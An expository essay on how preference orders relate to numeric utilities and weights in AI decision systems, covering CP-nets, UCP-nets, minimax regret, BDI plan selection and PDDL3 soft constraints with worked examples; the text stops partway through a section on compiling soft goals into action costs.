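# Why practical agent systems reintroduce numeric utilities, and how far qualitative preferences can replace them

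## Preference orders, utilities and weights

A preference ranks one thing above another, while a utility is a number assigned to a single thing, with higher numbers for better things. People who design robots, planning programs and decision aids tend to start with preferences, since those are what users and engineers can state ("safety before comfort", "this answer is better than that one"). They tend to end up with utilities, or with scores, weights and rewards that serve the same purpose. Converting preferences into numbers sometimes changes nothing and sometimes adds a judgement that nobody made. Decision theorists can say fairly exactly when each happens.

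Economists have already abandoned numeric utilities once and then reintroduced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they long treated utility as a quantity of pleasure from which preference followed. Vilfredo Pareto objected in 1909 that nobody could measure this quantity accurately, and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, brought back numbers whose differences are meaningful, but they took the ranking as basic and constructed the numbers to fit it.

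### Ties and gaps

A delivery robot can reach a customer through the park, along the high street or beside the canal. The park is smooth but slow, the canal is quick but bumpy, and the high street is in between on both speed and smoothness. The robot's designer compares routes with one relation, "at least as good as". The designer prefers the park to the high street if the park is at least as good as the high street but not vice versa. Two routes tie if the relation holds in both directions, and they form a preference gap if it holds in neither.

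The relation is a preference order (mathematicians say "preorder") if it is reflexive and transitive. Reflexive means that each route is at least as good as itself. Transitive means that if the park is at least as good as the high street, and the high street is at least as good as the canal, then the park is at least as good as the canal. The order is complete if it ranks or ties every pair of routes, and incomplete otherwise.

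A gap is easy to mistake for a tie because the designer has no favourite in either case. *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) uses separate symbols for the two. Suppose the council resurfaces a few metres of the canal path. If the canal and the high street had tied, the improved canal must now win, by transitivity. If there was a gap between them, the improvement may well leave it open. Some gaps exist only because the designer has not thought hard enough, and reflection would close them in one way. Others could close in several ways, and some perhaps not at all, because the options have no common basis for comparison. The *Preferences* entry gives the example of comparing the destruction of the pyramids at Giza with the extinction of the giant panda.

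Economics textbooks usually assume completeness. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) describe preferences as answers to a questionnaire with three possible replies for each pair: I prefer this one, I prefer that one, or I regard them as equally desirable. The replies don't include "I can't say". Whether that is reasonable depends on what a preference is. If it is just a disposition to choose, completeness follows, because the robot will end up on some route. But if it is a judgement that one route is better, the designer may not have made that judgement.

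Transitivity is also a substantial requirement. Osborne and Rubinstein put a questionnaire online with 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, and only 15% of roughly 1,300 responses had no violations of transitivity. A quarter of the respondents were inconsistent over three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The stated preferences that a designer collects may therefore need some correction before they form any kind of order.

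### Numbering an order

Suppose the designer's order is complete, with the park first, then the high street, then the canal. The routes can then be numbered 3, 2 and 1. Any complete preference order over finitely many options can be numbered in this way, and Osborne and Rubinstein prove it with a procedure. The procedure assigns 1 to the worst option, or to all the options tied for worst, and removes them. It then assigns 2 to the worst of what remains, and continues until no options are left.

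Going through the options one at a time and keeping the worst so far always finds a worst option. Completeness ensures that any two options can be compared, and transitivity ensures that the option kept at the end is no better than any other. Two options then get the same number exactly when they tie, and otherwise the better one gets the higher number.

A designer who accepts these numbers has agreed to nothing new. Osborne and Rubinstein give an example with one option on top, two tied in the middle and one at the bottom, and number them 5, −1, −1 and −17. The drop of 16 at the bottom is no bigger, in any sense that concerns preference, than the drop of 6 at the top. The procedure can even handle strict priorities. A cinema-goer who cares first about sitting far back, and only then about sitting to the left, gets a number from 1 to 2,000 for each of 2,000 seats. (Finiteness does some work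 here, since over a continuum of outcomes some strict priorities have no numbering at all.)

The converse also holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, over a finite set, a numbering that matches the relation exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so once each route has a number, every pair of routes is ranked or tied, whether or not the designer compared them. A single numbering therefore cannot show that the designer left a pair unranked. At best, it respects all the preferences the designer stated and adds an order for the other pairs. To leave some pairs unranked, one needs several numberings and a rule that one route beats another only where all of them agree.

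### Rank labels, interval utilities and trade-off weights

Numbers that look alike can carry very different amounts of information. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to their numbers preserve their meaning. A calculation is legitimate on a scale if its result still holds after those changes.

The 3, 2 and 1 on the robot's routes are rank labels, so any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good. A median passes Stevens's test, since the middle item stays in the middle, but an average fails it. An example adapted from the *Decision Theory* entry shows how averaging these labels goes wrong under uncertainty. If the park leads with equal chances to outcomes labelled 2 and 4, and the canal to outcomes labelled 0 and 5, the park has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order,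 but the canal then has the higher average, 5 against 3, although the designer's preferences have not changed.

Psychologists routinely average rank data, often with fruitful results, and Stevens thought that outlawing the practice would probably serve no good purpose. The error depends on how unequal the steps between ranks are, so someone who has only the ranks cannot know how large it is.

An interval utility is a number whose differences carry meaning, and the usual way to get one is to ask about gambles. Give the canal 0 and the park 1. Then look for the gamble between park and canal that the designer finds exactly as good as the high street for certain. If that gamble needs a 3/4 chance of the park, the high street sits three quarters of the way up:

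u(high street) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4

A designer who thought the high street barely better than the canal would have accepted a much smaller chance of the park. The endpoints of the scale are arbitrary. If they are 1 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, the high street gets 4, and in general any change of the form u′ = au + b, with a positive, gives an equally good scale. Centigrade and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose ranking of gambles meets certain conditions has such a scale. Pigozzi and colleagues point out that a scale can also come from direct comparisons of differences, such as whether the step from canal to high street is at least as large as the step from high street to park.

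Interval utilities can be meaningfully averaged, weighted by probability. Their ratios are still meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, so we can't say that the park is twice as good as the high street. Adding two people's utilities requires a further assumption, because two customers may rank every route and every gamble identically even though one finds the worst route a torment and the other a mild nuisance.

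A trade-off weight does a different job. It fixes how much of one criterion offsets a given amount of another or, in the terms of Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, how much gain on one objective compensates for a lesser achievement on a different one. Score each route from 0 to 100 for speed and for smoothness, and combine the scores:

V = (w₁ × speed) + (w₂ × smoothness)

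A weight has meaning only relative to the scales it combines. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on smoothness, two points of speed offset exactly three points of smoothness. Multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing, since only their ratio matters. But if the speed scale is stretched tenfold to run from 0 to 1,000, the weight on speed must be divided by ten to keep the same trade-off.

People quite reliably set weights without considering how much the options differ on each criterion. A supplement to the British government's manual for appraising public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of a family buying a car. Safety sounds like the most important criterion, so it gets a large weight. But if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, the weight should be small, because the difference between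 the best and the worst hardly matters. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on this mistake. When people stated directly how important a criterion was, their weights did not depend on the range of outcomes on it, although the standard model requires them to.

Weights also need to be applied to interval scores. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) states that this holds even when the client wants only a ranking. Suppose we rank the robot's three routes on each criterion and use the ranks as scores. For speed, the canal gets 3, the high street 2 and the park 1. For smoothness, the order is reversed. With equal weights, all three routes total 4. Changing only the canal's speed score to 10 makes the canal win, changing only the park's smoothness score to 10 makes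 the park win, and changing only the high street's speed score to 2.9 makes the high street win. Each change preserves both rankings, so the rankings and the weights together do not determine a choice.

### When a number decides

Now suppose the designer has said only that the park is better than both other routes, but the robot's program stores 3 for the park, 2 for the high street and 1 for the canal. While the park is open, the missing preference between the high street and the canal does no harm, because the robot can choose the best route without it. If the park is closed, the robot takes the high street because 2 is greater than 1, though the designer never said that the high street was better than the canal.

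A system reintroduces utilities when a number decides a choice that the stated preferences left open. One can test for this by replacing the numbers with others that fit the stated preferences equally well and seeing whether the choice changes. When the stated order is complete, all the replacements share that order, and a method is ordinal if its choices stay the same under every such replacement. The robot could also have settled its choice without any claim about which route was better, by asking someone, tossing a coin or taking the first route on its list.

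Weights can decide in the same way. In a worked example in the British supplement, Option A scores 100, 75, 75 and 100 on four criteria, and Option C scores 80, 100, 40 and 30. Neither is better on every criterion, so the scores alone don't settle the choice. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15%, A wins by 85 to 78.5. With weights of 20, 60, 10 and 10%, C wins by 83 to 82.5. This is fine if the people responsible have thought about the trade-off and mean 50% rather than 60%, since the weight is then one of their stated preferences. It isn't one if a programmer entered 50 only because the formula required a number.

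### What AI researchers wanted from a qualitative theory

Standard decision theory needs a lot of input. For each action a it requires the probability of every outcome ω, and for each outcome a utility. It then recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ Pr(ω | a) × U(ω)

In the 1990s, AI researchers trying to automate decisions found that people rarely supply probabilities and utilities. For example, a client might tell a financial planner that he wants to retire at sixty. The planner works through some scenarios, and the client dislikes them all. He cannot say why he picked sixty, and his reasons for keeping his salary turn out to be stronger than his reasons for leaving. He decides to do nothing for five years. He never mentions a probability or a utility, and his preferences change during the conversation.

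People state preferences in general terms, such as preferring Italian food to Chinese tonight, and one such statement covers many particular meals. Many people are uncomfortable with numeric trade-offs or give inconsistent ones. A machine that acts on its own, such as a spacecraft or a cleaning robot, will also face unforeseen choices that have no stored utility, so it has to work out specific preferences from general guidelines. It should also be able to explain the result in terms its owner can follow.

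The researchers called their programme qualitative decision theory. They mainly wanted a division of labour in which people would use general statements to ask, explain and revise, and the machine would derive numbers from those statements for calculation. If the advice was wrong, an analyst would correct the statements and recompute instead of adjusting the numbers by hand. Few of the researchers meant to abolish numbers, and they did not expect purely qualitative information to settle the trade-offs in most practical decisions. At the end of the decade they still saw a large gap between these ideas and workable applications.

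The term "qualitative" covered several different approaches. Judea Pearl's version kept integers, each standing for a rough order of magnitude of probability or desirability. Michael Wellman's networks recorded only the direction of an influence, for instance that one event makes another more likely. Possibility theory, which grew partly out of fuzzy logic, replaced both probabilities and utilities with positions on ordered scales, but it could support few recommendations without some link between the two scales. Other researchers developed logics of ceteris paribus preference, in which one feature is better than another when everything else is equal. Several of these approaches use arithmetic or a common scale, so calling a method qualitative does not show how much it assumes beyond an order.

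Designers who go back to numbers usually give one or more of five reasons. Comparing two stored numbers is quicker than deriving a comparison from a long list of statements. When criteria or people disagree, a weighted sum can still rank options that a unanimity rule would leave unranked. Most search and learning algorithms improve a numerical objective. Weighing a small chance of disaster against a likely modest gain requires some measure of how much worse the disaster is. Finally, an agent that always picks the highest number cannot have circular preferences, which would let a trader drain its money through a series of swaps that it willingly accepts.

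## Turning preference statements into scores

Speed is one reason for replacing preference statements with scores, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely when it applies. Most of their results concern ceteris paribus preferences, which compare options that are otherwise alike. When the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson was discussing with his wife which table to buy for the living room, he said that a round table was better than a square one, meaning a square one of about the same height, wood and price. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes his remark and presents a way to store and use such preferences without numbers.

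General statements can also be read more strongly. In *Preference Handling*, Brafman and Domshlak consider someone who prefers automatic to manual transmission in a minivan. This could mean that every automatic minivan beats every manual one, or that a typical automatic beats a typical manual. The ceteris paribus reading is the weakest, since it ranks two minivans only if they are identical except for the transmission. A program that uses this reading is unlikely to draw conclusions the speaker would reject, but it will leave many pairs unranked. For example, if someone prefers automatic to manual and red to white, the program can't tell from those preferences whether they would prefer a white automatic or a red manual.

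### CP-nets

A CP-net (conditional preference network) consists of a graph and a set of tables. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate it with a dinner whose variables are main course, soup and wine. For each variable, the diner names the other variables that affect their preference among its values. These are its parents, and the graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable. The diner then fills in the variable's table by ranking its values for every combination of its parents' values.

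| Variable | Parent | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat over fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat, fish soup over vegetable soup; with fish, vegetable soup over fish soup |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup, white over red; with vegetable soup, red over white |

An improving flip changes one variable to a value that the diner prefers, given its parents, and leaves everything else alone. One dinner beats another if a series of improving flips leads from the worse dinner to the better one. Starting from the worst dinner, the flips run as follows:

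1. Fish, fish soup, red wine.
2. Fish, fish soup, white wine.
3. Fish, vegetable soup, white wine.
4. Either meat, vegetable soup, white wine (Dinner A) or fish, vegetable soup, red wine (Dinner B).
5. Meat, vegetable soup, red wine.
6. Meat, fish soup, red wine.
7. Meat, fish soup, white wine.

No series of flips leads from A to B or from B to A, so the diner's five preferences don't rank one against the other. They do rank the other 27 of the 28 pairs. Exactly two strict rankings of all eight dinners fit the preferences, and they differ only in which of A and B ranks higher. Dinner A has the wrong soup for its main course and the wrong wine for its soup, while Dinner B has only the wrong main course. The preferences don't determine whether one fault at the top of the graph is worse than two faults lower down.

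The graph does rank single faults, however. The flip from the second dinner to the third replaces fish soup with vegetable soup and leaves the diner with the wrong wine. It is still an improvement, because the diner's preference about soup holds whatever the wine. So a wrong soup is worse than a wrong wine and, by the same reasoning, a wrong main course is worse than a wrong soup. The diner never stated these priorities, which come from the direction of the arrows. A diner who cares more about the wine would have to draw a different graph.

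If the arrows form no loop and the tables contain no ties, at least one ranking always fits, but ties can cause contradictions. Suppose someone is happy with a black or white jacket but wants the shirt to match, and the program records the two jackets as tied. The all-black outfit then beats a black jacket with a white shirt, which ties with the all-white outfit. The all-white outfit beats a white jacket with a black shirt, which ties with the all-black outfit. The all-black outfit would therefore have to beat itself.

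### Quick questions and slow ones

Finding the best dinner takes one sweep through the graph. The program picks meat, then fish soup because the main course is meat, then white wine because the soup is fish. The sweep's running time grows only in proportion to the number of variables. If the kitchen has run out of fish soup, the program fixes the soup as vegetable and repeats the sweep, which gives meat, vegetable soup and red wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that lays out medical records this way. A doctor states how the scans, graphs and notes should appear by default. When a reader opens a scan, the program treats that choice as fixed and rearranges the rest.

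Sorting a list is also quick if any order compatible with the statements will do. To put one product above another, a program only has to show that the lower one isn't better, which is easier than showing that the higher one is. Some positions in the list then reflect no preference, because options that the statements don't compare, such as Dinners A and B, still have to appear in some order.

Testing whether one outcome beats another can be much slower. A program may need this test when it chooses from an irregular list of options, because the sweep may lead to a dinner that isn't on the list. The program must find a series of improving flips from one outcome to the other or establish that none exists. The series can be long, because a variable may have to change and change back so that the variables below it can improve.

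Boutilier and colleagues prove a limit for two-valued variables: each variable needs at most one flip more than the total for the variables that depend directly on it. In a chain of ten variables, that allows one flip for the last variable, two for the one before it and so on up to ten for the first, or 55 altogether. Where arrows branch and rejoin, the limit can grow exponentially. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on the shape of the graph:

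| Acyclic CP-net with two-valued variables | Testing whether one outcome beats another |
|---|---|
| Each variable has at most one parent (a directed tree) | Time quadratic in the number of variables |
| No loops even if we ignore the arrows' directions (a polytree) | Time polynomial in the size of the net |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| A polynomially bounded number of paths between any two variables | NP-complete |
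| No restriction on paths | Open in 2004 |

No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Brafman and Domshlak class the hardest CP-nets as PSPACE-complete problems, which most computer scientists believe to be harder still. Fargier and Mengin (2021) point out in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* that this makes such preferences awkward for product configurators, which have to respond while a customer waits. One remedy is to convert the statements in advance into a form that gives quick answers, even if it takes up far more space.

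If each outcome has a score, a program can compare two outcomes quickly by comparing two numbers. Fargier and Mengin also discuss lexicographic preference trees, which allow quick comparisons without numbers. The program works down through the attributes in order of importance until it reaches one on which the two options differ. However, the user has to accept strict priorities among the attributes.

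### Four scores for the same statements

In *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), McGeachie and Doyle turn preference statements directly into scores. They describe each outcome as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a programming tutor got an A in Software Engineering. If a student prefers tutors who did, the program draws an arrow from each tutor with the A to the otherwise identical tutor without it. It does the same for every other statement. If the statements are consistent, the arrows never form a loop, and one outcome is preferred to another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

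McGeachie and Doyle define four utility functions on this graph:

- The minimizing function counts the steps on the longest path down from an outcome.
- The descendant function counts all the outcomes below it.
- The maximizing function takes the length of the longest path anywhere in the graph and subtracts the length of the longest path that ends at the outcome.
- The topological function lists all the outcomes in some order that respects the arrows and numbers them from the bottom up.

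The example has seven outcomes and four stated preferences: m1 over m2, m3 over m4, m4 over m5, and m4 over m6. None of these preferences involves m7.

| Outcome | Minimizing | Descendant | Maximizing | Topological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| m2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| m3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| m4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| m5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| m6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| m7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

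All four columns are consistent with all four statements, but they differ on m1 and m3, which nobody compared. The minimizing and descendant functions rank m3 above m1, the topological function ranks m1 above m3, and the maximizing function scores them equally. The unmentioned m7 ties for last place in two columns and for first in another. It is last in the topological column only because of the listing used, and another valid listing would put it first. A shop that used these scores to recommend products would be ranking products it knew nothing about, and the ranking would depend on which function its programmer had picked.

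The scores can also mislead where the ranking is complete. The statements put m3 above m4 and m4 above m5. Suppose a program must choose between m4 for certain and a fair coin flip between m3 and m5, and it picks whichever has the higher average score. Under the minimizing function, the two options tie:

coin flip: (2 + 0) / 2 = 1, m4: 1

Under the descendant function, m4 wins:

coin flip: (3 + 0) / 2 = 1.5, m4: 2

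Like the numbers on the delivery robot's routes, these scores are only rank labels, so their averages do not show which option is better.

McGeachie and Doyle call the functions ordinal. But in a companion paper, *Efficient Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2002), they justify the conversion partly because automated methods must repeatedly compute the expected utilities of actions. The functions have the right form for that calculation, but it also requires information about gambles, which statements about guaranteed outcomes cannot supply.

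The conversion can also take a lot of computation. N binary features give 2ᴺ possible outcomes, and McGeachie and Doyle show four short rules that rank all 16 outcomes of four features in a single line. Counting from the top of the line to the bottom takes 15 steps, and each additional feature doubles the line's length. A program can compute some scores in advance so that later scoring is faster, but it then does much of the work before scoring any outcomes.

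The companion paper reduces the cost by dividing the features into groups, scoring each group separately and adding the results:

u(m) = t₁u₁(m) + t₂u₂(m) + … + tₖuₖ(m)

The t's are trade-off weights, which the user never chooses. A linear program (a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities) searches for weights that fit all the user's statements. The method also assumes that features are independent unless two of the user's rules show otherwise, so if the user forgets to mention a dependence, the resulting function omits it.

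### Scores inside the network

*UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2001) keeps the graph of a CP-net but puts numbers in its tables. The utility of an outcome is the sum of one number from each table. For the dinner, we might give 1 point for the right wine, 2 points for the right soup, *d* points for meat, and nothing otherwise. Dinner A then scores *d*, and Dinner B scores 2 + 1 = 3.

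In a UCP-net, an improvement in one variable must add at least as many points as it can take away from the variables that depend directly on it. The right soup adds 2 points and can lower the wine score by at most 1. Meat can lower the soup score by 2, so its own score, *d*, must be more than 2 to keep the diner's strict preference for it. Every value of *d* above 2 reproduces all 27 of the diner's ranked pairs, but Dinner B wins by 3 to 2.5 when *d* = 2.5, and Dinner A wins by 4 to 3 when *d* = 4.

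This requirement lets a program find the best dinner in one sweep through the variables, whereas finding the best outcome can be hard in a sum without it. Comparing two dinners is quick either way, because the program only has to add up their points. However, some utility functions do not meet the requirement. Suppose someone gives 9 points to an all-black outfit, 8 to an all-white one, and only 1 or 2 to the mixed ones. The best shirt depends on the jacket and the best jacket depends on the shirt, so neither variable can come first. The designer can instead treat the whole outfit as one variable with four values, which is reasonable as long as such clusters stay small.

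The numbers in a UCP-net are meant to be interval utilities. The user calibrates the values in each table by comparing gambles, then answers further questions to set the trade-off weights between tables. The result contains much more information than the original CP-net, but the user supplied the extra information.

In *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2004) instead derive the numbers from the qualitative statements. They prove that every acyclic CP-net has a matching value function that is a sum of small tables, one for each variable together with its parents. The result also covers statements of importance, such as "departure time is more important than airline", but the tables must be larger if importance depends on circumstances. Each statement becomes a set of linear inequalities on the table entries, and the program may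 use any solution. For the dinner, a solver could return a function in which meat is worth 2.5 points or one in which it is worth 4, and that difference would decide between A and B even though the diner expressed no preference between them. Brafman and Domshlak acknowledge in their tutorial that choosing a single function adds assumptions that the user's statements may not warrant.

A system can correct some of these assumptions by asking for feedback. Brafman and colleagues built one for booking flights. It turns a traveller's statements into a value function and displays the ten flights with the highest scores. The traveller accepts one or points out the best of the ten. Pointing out the best adds nine inequalities, and the program computes a new function. In tests with real New York–Boston flights and simulated travellers, the system identified the best flight immediately in 73% of cases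 and within three rounds in 89%. When the travellers left some preferences unstated, it succeeded within three rounds in 76% of cases. A simpler model that ignored conditional preferences needed many more rounds.

The system would probably do worse with real travellers than in these experiments. The experimenters gave each simulated traveller a random value function of the same compact form that the system was trying to fit. Real preferences may not have that form, even if they are consistent. Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *Graphically structured value-function compilation*, show that a compact function may no longer exist once a user also ranks particular outcomes.

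Suppose a traveller prefers hotels with a pool, with breakfast and with parking, other things being equal, and the compact function adds a separate score for each. When neither hotel has parking, the traveller prefers one with only a pool to one with only breakfast, so the pool must score higher. When both have parking, the traveller would rather have breakfast than a pool, so breakfast must score higher. These preferences are consistent, but no three scores fit them. The flight system collects rankings of particular flights in every round, so it could have the same problem with a consistent traveller.

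Brafman and Domshlak's tutorial describes a way to avoid the limit. The program gives a weight to every combination of feature values, such as "red", "used" and "red and used", so it can represent any value function. Machine-learning techniques let it do this without listing the combinations, whose number grows exponentially. But this larger family of functions contains even more that fit the statements, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. The tutorial's rule favours small weights, which is mathematically convenient but isn't something the user asked for.

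### Keeping every function that fits

The program can also refuse to choose a single function. For the dinner, it can keep every value of *d* above 2 and rank one dinner above another only if all these values agree. This preserves both the 27 ranked pairs and the gap between A and B. (Under suitable conditions, a set of utilities can represent any incomplete preference order in this way.)

Decision analysts use the same idea in robust ordinal regression. The user ranks a few familiar options, and the program considers all the value functions of a chosen form that reproduce the ranking. One option is *necessarily* at least as good as another if all these functions score it at least as high, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one of them does. Dinners A and B are each possibly at least as good as the other, but neither is necessarily so. The necessary ranking may still depend on the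 chosen form, because an analyst who assumes that scores add up across criteria excludes some functions that fit the user's statements.

Ha and Haddawy (1999), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, apply this approach to gambles. In their example, outcomes have three attributes, each of which is better present than absent. The utility function has seven unknown weights, one for each attribute and one for each combination. The user states that having the first attribute without the second is better than having the second without the first, other things being equal. Every function that fits then prefers the first and third attributes for certain to the following gamble:

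- a 50% chance of the second and third attributes
- a 30% chance of the first alone
- a 20% chance of the second alone

That conclusion is fairly easy to reach, because the certain outcome is better than every possible result of the gamble. If the gamble also offered a small chance of all three attributes, some utility functions would rank it higher and others would not. Ha and Haddawy's program would then report that it cannot tell which option is better.

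Keeping all the functions can also take a lot of computation. Eight attributes require 255 weights, and the running time of Ha and Haddawy's algorithm can grow exponentially with the number of weights. They accept this because people usually take much longer to answer questions than computers do to process the answers.

When the functions disagree and a choice is due, a program can use minimax regret. The regret of an option, under a given function, is how far it falls short of the best option. The program finds each option's largest regret under any function that fits and picks the option for which this is smallest. Brafman and Domshlak give an example with four options and four possible value functions:

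| Option | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| o2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| o3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| o4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each function gives a different option the highest score, but o3 is never more than 1 point below the best, so minimax regret selects it. If the score of o4 under V1 rises from 4 to 40, all four rankings stay the same, but the largest regret of o3 jumps to 37 while that of o4 remains 3, so minimax regret selects o4 instead. Minimax regret is therefore not ordinal. Brafman and Domshlak warn that differences in value usually have no clear meaning and recommend treating the rule as an intuitive heuristic. Even if each function is an interval utility, comparing regrets across functions requires a common scale, much as comparing two people's utilities does.

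The answer can also depend on how far the unknown weights may range. For UCP-nets, Boutilier and colleagues compute minimax regret with one linear program for each ordered pair of actions, which requires upper and lower bounds on the weights. Suppose meat is worth between 2 and 6 points. Dinner A can fall short of Dinner B by at most 1 point, and B can fall short of A by as much as 3, so minimax regret selects A. If the upper limit is 3.5 instead, B can fall short by at most half a point, and minimax regret selects B. Boutilier and colleagues suggest starting with very loose bounds, which here would favour A even if the diner had said nothing about how much meat matters.

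A program with data on many earlier users could assign probabilities to the possible functions or rankings, but it would still need a rule for turning those probabilities into a choice. Suppose there are ten flights and nine equally likely rankings. Each ranking has a different flight in first place, but the same flight always comes second. A program that picks the flight most likely to be the favourite will never pick the second-place flight, although it looks like the best choice. To pick it, the program needs to give some credit for second place, and the rankings do not determine how much.

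It may be better to ask the user another question. Boutilier and colleagues' procedure calculates how much each answer to each question would reduce the largest regret, then asks the question whose least helpful answer would reduce it most. It stops when the remaining regret is small or when no question is worth the user's trouble. Because the procedure looks only one question ahead, it can miss two questions that are useful only in combination. For the dinner, the program could ask whether the diner would rather have A or B. If the diner has no answer, all the values of *d* above 2 remain possible, and the program must either leave the choice open or settle it by a rule not based on the diner's preferences.

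## Planners and goal-based agents

A flight-booking program can ask the traveller another question, but an agent halfway through a task often has nobody to ask. Many designers of such agents started with goals instead of utilities. A goal is either achieved or not, so an agent doesn't have to rank anything if it has only one way to achieve each goal and can achieve them all. Designers added numbers when an agent had several ways to reach a goal or could not achieve all its goals together.

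### Choosing among ready-made plans

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores beliefs about the world, goals (its desires) and the plans it has committed to (its intentions). The programmer writes a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a goal or event that triggers it, a context condition that specifies when it can be used, and a list of actions and subgoals. When a goal comes up, the agent finds the plans whose context conditions hold, picks one and starts executing it. If that plan fails, the agent tries another.

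The architecture doesn't specify how to pick a plan, and AgentSpeak, the language on which many BDI systems are modelled, leaves the choice to a selection function. Padgham and Singh (2013), in *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans*, describe how programmers handle this. Some platforms take the first usable plan in the source code, which gives a fixed preference order without numbers. Some programmers write a "meta-plan", ordinary code that can encode any choice but is hard to explain to users. Others build the preference into the context conditions. To make an agent take the train on short trips, for example, they restrict the flight plan to distances over 500 km. The agent then can't fly a shorter distance even when the train is full.

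Padgham and Singh give each plan a number instead. Flying has a default value of 5, which becomes 7 for an airline with more than four stars and −10 during a volcanic ash warning. The train has a value of 3, or 8 for trips under 500 km. Since several conditions can hold at once, the developer must choose a function that combines their values. Suppose the trip is 600 km, the airline has five stars and there is an ash warning. If the function adds the values, flying gets 7 − 10 = −3 and the agent takes the train. If it takes the maximum, flying gets 7 and the agent flies despite the warning. Padgham and Singh concede that such values are generally hard to assign and keep track of, but think this is acceptable here because a goal seldom has more than five types of plan.

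In *Preference-based reasoning in BDI agent systems*, Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues (2015) let the user supply the preferences. A traveller might state a preference for a plane over a train and a debit card over a credit card, without knowing which plans the agent has. The program works out in advance which properties each plan could produce, including through its subgoals, so that it can consider later choices when making early ones. In each preference statement, the user gives every alternative a value from 0 to 100, with lower values better. The program adds up a plan's values across all the statements and tries the plan with the lowest total first.

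Suppose the flight takes only credit cards and the train only debit cards, and the plan with the lower total wins. If the traveller gives 0 to the better alternative in each preference and 100 to the worse one, both plans score 100. If the traveller gives the train 60 instead of 100, the train wins, 60 to 100. If only credit gets 60, the flight wins by the same margin. The traveller's two preferences are the same in all three cases, so the values act as trade-off weights, whether or not the traveller thought of them that way.

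Visser and colleagues need much less arithmetic to order subgoals. If a traveller wants a hotel whenever the airline isn't Qantas, the agent should book the flight before the room. The program infers this order from the form of the statement, and counts statements only when they imply opposite orders.

Some BDI systems choose plans without numeric utilities. Visser and colleagues describe one by Hindriks and van Riemsdijk that uses preferences to eliminate actions, but ignores them if they would eliminate every action. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) uses CP-nets to choose among ways of refining a goal. The implementation needs only the inference engine that already handles the agent's beliefs. The preferences may still leave two plans unranked, but the agent can try either one and switch to the other if the first fails.

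### Weighted violations in PDDL3

An automated planner builds its own sequence of actions from a description of what each action does. In the standard Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), any sequence that reaches the goal originally counted as a solution. PDDL3, introduced for the 2006 International Planning Competition, added preferences, which are conditions that a plan may violate at a price. For a delivery robot, the relevant lines might be:

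```
(forall (?p - parcel)
  (preference dry (always (not (wet ?p)))))
(preference home (at end (at robot depot)))

(:metric minimize
  (+ (* 1 (is-violated dry))
     (* 3 (is-violated home))))
```

The names `dry` and `home` connect the conditions to the metric. `is-violated` counts how many instances of a preference the plan breaks, so two wet parcels count twice. A plan that soaks both parcels but brings the robot home scores 2. A plan that keeps them dry but leaves the robot elsewhere scores 3, so the planner soaks the parcels. If the weight on `dry` is 2 instead of 1, the scores are 4 and 3, so the planner keeps the parcels dry.

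A PDDL3 preference is therefore a single desirable condition, not a comparison. A modeller can specify that dry parcels matter more than a robot at the depot only through the metric. Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) describe the usual metric as the sum of all action costs plus a penalty for each failed soft constraint.

The 2006 planning competition had a track called "qualitative preferences", and Percassi and Gerevini, in *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata*, note that the name is still used for this class of preferences. It refers to their content, such as whether a condition should hold throughout the plan or at some point during it. The problems still had numeric metrics, and the organisers compared planners by the weighted violations in their plans.

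### Soft goals as action costs

A soft goal is a condition that adds value if it holds at the end of a plan but isn't required. A plan's utility is the total value of the soft goals it achieves minus the cost of its actions. Researchers wrote special planners for these problems because a planner seemed to have to decide which soft goals to pursue as well as how to achieve them. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, prove that an ordinary planner that minimises action costs can also solve these problems.

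Their method replaces each soft goal with a compulsory goal that the planner can reach in two ways. A *collect* action is free but requires the soft goal to be true. A *forgo* action requires the soft goal to be false and costs as much as the soft goal is worth. The planner can use these actions only after a marker action has ended the real plan.

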